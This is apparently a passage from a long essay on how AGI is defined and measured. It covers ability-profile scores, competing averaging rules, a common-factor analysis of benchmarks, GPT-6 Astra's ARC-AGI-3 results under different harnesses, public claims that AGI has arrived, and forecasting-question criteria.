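Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid's two columns treat generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality instead, which rise with the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. This is a good objection, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower by any amount. A system that was expert in law, medicine and programming but hopeless at everything else would fit badly in either column. Five levels describe it better, though they replace one disputed boundary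 with four. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that generality isn't enough for a technology to transform a society. The technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt other inventions, so someone mainly interested in social effects might want a different scale.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents Levels of AGI as a first step and tries to supply more of the missing detail. It says existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. To address this, it starts with a taxonomy of the important aspects of cognition that an AGI system should be able to match. The taxonomy would give testers a much better idea of what to test, but people could still disagree about which abilities are "important" and which ones a system "should" match.

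### Ten abilities and a score

The 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built the theory using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. For example, someone who can repeat a long string of digits can usually also repeat a long string of words, so both tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities above them, and general intelligence at the top. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it, at least implicitly.

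The theory doesn't fix the number of abilities at ten. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the list to sixteen broad abilities set out by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six sensory, motor and domain-specific abilities, including smell, touch and specialist knowledge, the last of which language models tend to do well on. The table shows the published scores, out of 10 for each ability.

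| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
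| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk, or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

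These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't show how 2026 systems would score. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* calls GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI". This fits the model's score of 57 out of 100, but the score is a poor guide to how much work or time remains. The remaining 43 points may be much harder to gain than the first 57, or a single advance in memory might add many of them at once.

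The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but none in storing new memories, and benchmark results in mathematics and programming wouldn't have revealed the memory gap. Psychologists' tests are good for finding such gaps because they include abilities that people find too easy to mention.

Only the ten broad abilities have equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues give the individual parts of each ability from 1 to 6 points. Oddly, planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse quickly and accurately. The number of points for memory also depends on how they drew up the list. McGrew's sixteen abilities include a single one for long-term storage and retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two and merged his two speed abilities into one, presumably deliberately, since McGrew is a co-author. Going back to his grouping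 would hardly change the published totals (GPT-5 would get about 58), but a future system that completely solved the storage problem would gain 10 points under the current list and only 5 under McGrew's.

The cut-off of 100 is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions ask for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture and the solution of an integral. Many people with good degrees would miss at least one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and say that 100 stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone who has been to college. Other researchers could reasonably test a few thousand graduates and put the line at their average score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes the definition among earlier efforts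 it criticises for weak human comparisons. Better comparisons would at least show how many people are above the line.

GPT-5's zero for memory storage raises the question of what counts as part of the system. Users already compensate for missing memory by making a model reread a long record of earlier work, and they reduce its false statements by letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth, partly because rereading everything becomes expensive and fails on work that lasts for weeks. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, takes nearly the opposite view of tools. He compares testing a model without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. A system that saves notes to a file and reads them the next morning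 can recall the name of a person it met yesterday, but whether that counts as long-term memory depends on which view the grader takes.

The grader matters more than on most tests, because Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions and sample questions instead of a fixed exam. They had good reason to avoid one, since a company can train its model on a fixed exam, and a model can pass without having the ability being tested. Graders can instead reword the questions or use better tests as they appear. However, two careful graders may give the same system different scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. This is tolerable for tracking progress, but it would be a serious problem if money or legal duties depended on the difference between 99 and 100.

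### Combining the scores

Suppose one system scores 90 on each of nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 60 on all ten. The first system's arithmetic mean is 81, but its geometric mean is 0 because of the single zero. The second system's mean is 60 either way. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on the choice of mean, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

Which rule seems better depends on the missing ability. If it is hearing, the first system could still do most office work, so a score of 0 seems far too low. But 81 seems far too high if the system lacks memory and forgets each day's work by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they give almost the same example to warn that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it. The choice of rule doesn't affect their own cut-off, which requires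 full marks in everything, but it matters when someone sets a lower cut-off or uses the score to say how close AGI is.

Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries not to depend on any single rule. He uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as p becomes very negative it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (He worked from a total of 58 for GPT-5, where the current version of the definition gives 57.)

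He also simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 instead of 0 for memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean of the published scores would rise from 0 to about 54. A laboratory that wanted a higher score would therefore work on different abilities depending on which mean was used.

Averaging over many rules still requires a decision about which rules to include. Fourati chose the range from −1 to 1 because it penalises weaknesses without letting the worst score decide everything. That is reasonable, but so are other ranges. With GPT-5's memory score left at exactly 0, his range gives about 22, a range from 0 to 1 gives about 44, and one from −5 to 1 gives about 7. Someone who thinks strengths can partly make up for weaknesses, but disagrees with Fourati about how much, could defend a very different number.

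Fourati argues that 24 is closer to the truth than 58 because GPT-5 also did badly on a hard set of visual puzzles, where versions of it scored 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7 is likewise close to its 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. An easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic mean just as well. The score also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In Fourati's second example, the same method gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 67 on 17 benchmarks that Google had published, but none of them tested storing memories from one day to the next. Fourati warns that such a percentage can't measure progress towards AGI unless the tasks cover every essential ability.

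Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, raise a different problem with averages. Two systems can have the same mean score when one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails scattered trivial ones, yet most people would trust the first more. They suggest ordering tasks by difficulty, measuring how widely a system's successes are spread along that scale, and counting a system as more general when the spread is smaller.

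On its own, this measure can rate a weaker system as more general than a stronger one. If one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another does the same up to difficulty 10, Dhar and colleagues' formula rates the first as about 32 times as general as the second, because its successes cover less of the scale. The measure captures consistency, which is useful, but a very weak system can be perfectly consistent. The measure therefore has to be combined with a measure of ability, and somebody has to decide how.

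### Whether model scores share one factor

These disputes about weights and averages would matter less if a model that was better at one thing were always better at everything else, because nearly any way of combining the scores would then rank the models in the same order.

Krakauer tested this by treating models like people taking a battery of tests. He collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Developers rarely report every benchmark for every model, so 58% of the scores are missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. He had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

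Krakauer applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to these scores. It finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model and shows how much of the total variation that combination accounts for. He calls this combination G, after the g factor in human intelligence research. G accounted for 90% of the variation between models, compared with a typical 40–60% for people.

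Part of that 90% arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, among children aged from five to fifteen, scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and long jump would correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict on each benchmark and analysed what remained. G still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive, so the common factor in these benchmarks isn't just a side effect of progress. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found that g accounted for 66% across 591 models.

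The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. On the five benchmarks, G accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months, but each figure comes from only seven models. He attributes the drop to laboratories starting to build models in different ways. The figure for the period after September 2024 is lower still, at 64%, but it comes from four models on four benchmarks, too few for the statistical test he used elsewhere. In that test he shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see how large a second factor could appear by chance, and he never found one larger than chance would explain.

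He also argues that models specialise in ways G does not show. When he removed G from the scores, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he concludes that abilities trade off against one another. Most of that average follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards G, so after its removal each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark forces lower ones elsewhere. Five quantities under this constraint have an average correlation of about −0.25 if they vary by similar amounts, whatever the models are like. The individual pairs may still be informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming, which suggests two groups of skills within the general trend.

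Even the strong result, the 77%, does not explain why the scores correlate. Psychologists debate the same question about people. Some think that g is a real capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, and others that it merely summarises many abilities that overlap or help one another to develop. The second view is easier to defend for language models, because most of them learn from similar text with similar methods. Dhar and colleagues go further and argue that testers can measure how broadly a system performs without assuming that any "intelligence" lies behind its performance.

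A common factor would be a good reason to rank models by a single number, at least on the kinds of task that Krakauer included, but it wouldn't show where on the ranking general AI begins. Three models that scored 10, 20 and 30 on every benchmark would have a perfect common factor, and all three would be bad at everything. Correlations also can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. If all models score zero on storing memories, their scores don't differ, so the ability drops out of G. None of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests sight, hearing or long-term memory, where Hendrycks and colleagues found most of the gaps.

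Krakauer publishes G on a scale from 0 to 100, on which GPT-4 scores 58, about twice its score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. But 0 is the score of the weakest of his 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, and 100 is the score of the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview. Adding a stronger model would therefore lower the other models' scores even if their abilities stayed the same.

To get a cut-off from G, researchers would have to connect it to something outside the tests. In people, g helps to predict educational success and performance at work. A comparable study of AI might find that models below a certain G need constant help with most jobs, while models above it can work alone, which would be a strong reason to draw the line there. The evidence so far is mixed. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on puzzle benchmarks meant to test intelligence with users' preferences and with practical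 tasks such as extracting names from a text, and found only a limited relationship. Krakauer's G comes from a different set of benchmarks and might predict practical work better.

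## GPT-6 Astra and the claims that AGI has arrived

The ten-ability score and Krakauer's G both measure what a system can already do. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns to do something new. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks on a test built around his idea, and Greg Brockman cited the result when he said the AGI era had begun. OpenAI and the people who ran the test largely agree on the scores, so this is a good case for examining whether evidence can settle what counts as AGI.

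### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet set out his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its latest test, summarises it as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than performance at particular tasks. If two people play a card game equally well, but one needed three practice hands to reach that level and the other needed 3,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, at least at card games. The distinction between skill and intelligence matters for AI because developers can often produce a skill by training a system on an enormous number of examples. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, therefore counts a system as AGI if it can learn anything people can, using no more resources than they do.

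ARC-AGI-3 applies this definition with simple computer games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to try things, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. An AI system's short prompt tells it only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to format its moves. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private so that developers can't train on them.

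The score depends on the number of actions. For each completed level it is roughly:

(h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a cap limits the credit for playing better than the human. A system could therefore get a total of 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or by matching the human on 63% of the games and scoring zero on the others.

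To find h, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it then ranked the people who had completed it and used the result of someone near the middle, such as the third best of five. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making the human baseline look low, but its estimate suggests that 100% is well above average human play.

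When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best models from four leading companies scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

### Two scores for the same model

In September ARC Prize ran Astra on its semi-private set of 55 games and published the results. It tested the same model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls a model's memory, tools and inputs during a test. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

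With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward and loses the private reasoning it did before each move. It wrote these notes in a dense shorthand of its own, such as "retract10 to2" for one step in a plan to change the lengths of some moving parts. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the adapter condenses earlier material so that the model can keep using it, a process called compaction.

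The adapter affected Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize tested six levels of effort, and Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

OpenAI had argued for preserving reasoning in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games. The harness then in use discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so it considers a test that discards it a poor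 guide to how the models perform in use.

ARC Prize originally planned to allow no harnesses on its official leaderboard, because people can write winning strategies into them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a game, while on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. That was a good reason to exclude advice about particular games, but it doesn't obviously apply to the adapter, which only helps the model keep track of its own work. The human testers could remember their thoughts between moves without having to write them down.

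The Standard harness also has good reasons in its favor. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and outsiders can read the notes, whereas ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further, arguing that an "assembled system" scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model. This overstates the difference, since the article also says that any developer can use the features involved.

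Brockman's view of memory supports using the higher score. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that whether a system remembers through its trained weights, a scratchpad or some other means is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt. But if all added software counts, it is hard to say where the system ends. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze-like game, Astra built a route-finder and a program to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, though even the Standard harness relies on written notes.

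Running the games again could not show whether Astra's preserved reasoning is part of Astra, because the answer depends on what someone wants to know. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, while the adapter gives a better idea of what a customer's system can do. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a common mistake. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

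### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, but it accepts that Astra reached human parity on this measure. It called the results a major milestone, though it added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

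ARC Prize gave two reasons. When it launched the test, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world. This fits its definition, because people can also learn to calm an angry customer or speak Portuguese, and excellent play on coloured grids is only weak evidence about those abilities. But ARC Prize also replaces its tests as systems catch up, and in its paper it calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". Each new test can reveal something that people still learn more efficiently, but none can show that a system is AGI unless the designers eventually run out of such things to find.

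The choice of what to count as efficiency also matters. The foundation's paper lists data, time, computing power and risk as resources a learner might use, and calls reducing them all to a count of actions an "opinionated" decision. People were much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on Astra's 99.9% run, or about $340 per game, while it paid human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Someone who measures learning efficiency by cost could accept every number in the report and still deny that Astra had matched people.

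It is also unclear how new the games were to Astra. The foundation found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the number code for colours from the foundation's earlier tests though nobody had told it the code, which suggests that its training included a lot of material from those tests. If a company trained a model on thousands of games resembling ARC-AGI-3, a high score would be weaker evidence that the model learns quickly. ARC Prize reports no sign of this with Astra. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was not discussing the model's internal details, so outsiders can't easily check.

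### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's claim was more tentative than the headlines suggested. According to Information Age, he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might look back on Astra as the model that began it. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He also said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

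This is mostly a prediction about how people will use the word. It could come true even if there is no fact about which of the three models was the first AGI. Brockman's opinion also doesn't seem to have triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, since his interviewer understood that AGI was no longer part of it. OpenAI's official account avoided the term and listed benchmark results instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

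Jensen Huang of Nvidia has twice said that AGI has been achieved. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Geo.tv (2026) reports that he had in mind examples such as an AI agent creating a social app that briefly attracts millions of users. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Kahn (2026) noted that recent research papers had concluded that AGI had not been achieved.

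Huang's post of 6 September, "AGI has arrived", credited Astra. This is consistent with his claim in March that AGI already existed only if he meant something more demanding the second time, and he didn't say what. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the post also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained the model. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to want a definition before giving it much weight.

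### Older tests, applied to Astra

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, tried to supply what the two men had left out. On 10 September, its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The table shows some of its evidence. OpenAI reported the last four scores itself.

| Test | What it examines | Evidence on Astra |
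|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Conversation like a person's | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers can't account for | Only from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working from a command line | 57.9% |
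| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions, with tools | 57.2% |

The comparison also covers the coffee test, a robot student, tests of whether a machine could do human jobs, and benchmarks for driving and laboratory science. The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions that researchers have proposed. It also concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so evaluating Astra on every dimension would still not settle which tests it had to pass.

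Its treatment of mathematics raises another version of the harness question. Within days of the Astra claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. The society warns that abilities spread across several systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them. The internal model's proof can't count as Astra's when judging whether Astra is AGI, though one might reasonably count both models together when asking whether OpenAI possesses AGI.

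### The case for an earlier arrival

Some people thought AGI had arrived before September. Early in 2026 the investment firm Sequoia defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and said it already existed. Briggs rejects this claim in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, arguing that software only follows its script. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) made a more careful argument. They start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, as well as strong performance within each, and use familiar examples to show how much is enough.

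Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an excerpt from the comment, gives some of their evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Language models had also performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments then confirmed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist, which would mean that AGI predates Astra.

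The philosopher Edward Feser replied the same month in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He objects that their definition is circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that requires intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would count pyrite as gold. He argues that skill at mathematics or language results from intelligence but is not its essence. He takes that essence to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

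The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer, because Chen and colleagues can list the tasks without using the word "intelligence", although they then have to defend the list. The comparison with pyrite helps Feser less than it seems to, because assayers tell pyrite from gold by how the two behave in tests, whereas Feser believes that an imitation of intelligence remains an imitation however well it performs. He compares AI to stage magic, where better tricks never add up to real magic. But a conjuror only appears to saw someone in half, whereas a program that writes out a valid proof has produced one. Feser can reply, following Searle, that the symbols mean something only to the people who read them. That is a serious position about minds, but it puts calculators, chess programs and Astra on the same side of the line, so it can't be used to tell a narrow system from a general one.

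*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes a more modest criticism, objecting to the question more than the answer. It says that Chen and colleagues move from general intelligence to AGI as if the terms meant the same thing, and that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

### What more testing could settle

The right test could settle some of the disagreement about Astra. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Researchers could check this by giving the same tasks to eight-year-olds and Astra. But Walsh was doubting that Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities. He could be right and Astra could still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers only *most* economically valuable work.

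The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work projects, but worse by about the same margin on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance, The Next Web reports. More results like these would help show whether Astra meets the charter's definition. They wouldn't resolve an objection from Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who asks why economic value should define general intelligence at all, when it leaves out things like care and ethical judgement.

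Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a strange reason to deny that a system is general, since most people can't do everything Goertzel can. Whether Astra lacks a creative spark is partly a question of fact that examples of its work could help answer, but people would first have to agree on what counts as creative and whether a general system needs to be creative.

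Gary Marcus, who had criticised Huang's post, has proposed a more definite standard with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They listed ten very different tasks and said that a system that could do at least eight would provide strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester objects that several of the tasks seem to require superintelligence, and accuses critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts. If judges can agree on which tasks a system has completed, they can settle whether it meets the standard, but Forrester's objection would remain because it is about which tasks belong on the list.

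## Forecasting questions that have to settle whether AGI exists

People can argue about Astra without settling the matter, but a forecasting question such as "When will AGI arrive?" needs a definite answer before forecasts can be scored. Its author therefore has to state in advance what would count as AGI. These written conditions are called resolution criteria. Some authors list tests that a system must pass, while others name a group of people and ask forecasters to predict what that group will say.

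### Two lists of tests

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, hosts two long-running questions that rely on lists of tests. A user called Anthony (2020) opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. The more demanding *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August. The table gives the first question's conditions from an early version and the second's as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold is a rival site where people bet with play money.

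| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The jug didn't fit in the box because it was too tall" | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a set of questions by Dan Hendrycks and others |
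| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students in the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each |
| Game or robotics | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

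The early version of the question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so a system that met the conditions in the left-hand column would have counted as AGI. Under the present title, the same system would be only "weakly general". The new title gave forecasters no reason to change their predicted date for a machine exploring all 24 rooms.

A system must meet all four conditions, so a strength in one can't make up for a weakness in another. The knowledge condition in the stronger question requires both a minimum score in every subject and a minimum average. A system that scored 95% in every subject except one, where it scored 70%, would easily meet the required average but fail because of that one subject.

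Each condition is a fairly narrow task. Most of the generality comes from a further rule that a single "unified" system must meet them all. The system should be integrated enough, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the objects it sees while playing the game. This rule excludes four specialised programs behind one menu. It is less clear whether it excludes a language model that hands the game to a separate program and then reports the result. A developer could also train one model on these four tasks and little else, and the criteria include no other task to test whether the model is "applicable to many problems", as the rule requires.

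Even with written criteria, somebody therefore has to judge the difficult cases. A demonstration can settle either question, and so can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the conditions. Greg Brockman's remark that OpenAI had reached AGI wouldn't be enough, because he didn't say that Astra could do these four things. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies for the weaker question, the author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. For the stronger question, a committee of the same kind can rule without waiting for a demonstration or a statement.

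### Conditions that aged badly

The Loebner Prize was a contest for conversational programs. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* explains that the organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and never held the contest again, so it had already ended when Anthony opened his question. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) also depended on the prize, and its official result is "Ambiguous".

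The weaker AGI question survives because it asks only for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but people can disagree about the type. Someone could accept GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test in 2025, or insist on longer conversations with more expert judges. The choice could matter a great deal. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029. The median for the whole weakly general question was then about October 2027, so its forecasters seem to have expected an easier conversation test to be enough. (The two questions had different forecasters, 175 on one and about 1,700 on the other, which could also account for some of the gap.)

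The SAT condition has a different problem. It limits past papers, sensibly, to stop a system from memorising the exam. But developers now train language models on enormous collections of text, which probably contain far more than ten SAT papers, and they have no commercial reason to remove the papers. A model could get full marks on mathematics that was new to it and still fail the condition because of its training data.

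Montezuma's Revenge is an obstacle partly because nobody needs a machine that can play it. In Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person bet No because of the game and the "unified system" rule. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a current model might learn the game quickly, but someone still has to run the test and publish the result. The Ferrari task has the same problem and also requires a robot.

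### How a forecast can move later while AI improves

In early 2020 the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It had moved to October 2042 by about 2022, and to January 2026 a year later. The number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747 over that period, so new forecasters may account for some of the movement. January 2026 passed without a ruling. The table shows the medians from mid-2025 onwards.

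| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | 2 May 2027 | July 2032 |
| Late 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved more than a year later, although AI systems were improving quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example of this improvement from METR, which tests models on software tasks and measures how long the same tasks would take a human expert. On 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that the best model completed 80% of the time were ones that would take an expert about an hour and a half. When METR added a new model on 8 May, the figure rose to just over three hours.

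Much of the delay could come from the passage of time alone. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) put a quarter of the probability before 28 December 2025, half before 2 May 2027 and three-quarters before 9 May 2030. If they then learned only that no system had qualified by the end of December, they would have to drop the first quarter and scale up the rest to 100%. The new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5%, since half of the remaining 75% comes before it. That date falls between May 2027 and May 2030, and around the end of 2028 if the probability is spread evenly between them.

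The median in June 2026 was a few months earlier than that, so forecasters may have become more confident about AI progress while their date moved back. They may also have expected progress that wouldn't help meet these conditions. For example, doubling the amount of programming a model can do doesn't help meet the requirement that it be trained on fewer than ten SAT papers.

By late October 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again, by about nine months for weakly general AI and more than two years for the stronger question. OpenAI's release of Astra in between probably contributed. On 26 October, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the official date for weakly general AI would be before 23 September, which had already passed. A past date is still possible because the official date is the day the developers first describe the qualifying system in public, even if a ruling comes much later.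 Some forecasters may think that Astra or another existing model already qualifies, while others may not have updated their forecasts.

### Asking what a panel will say

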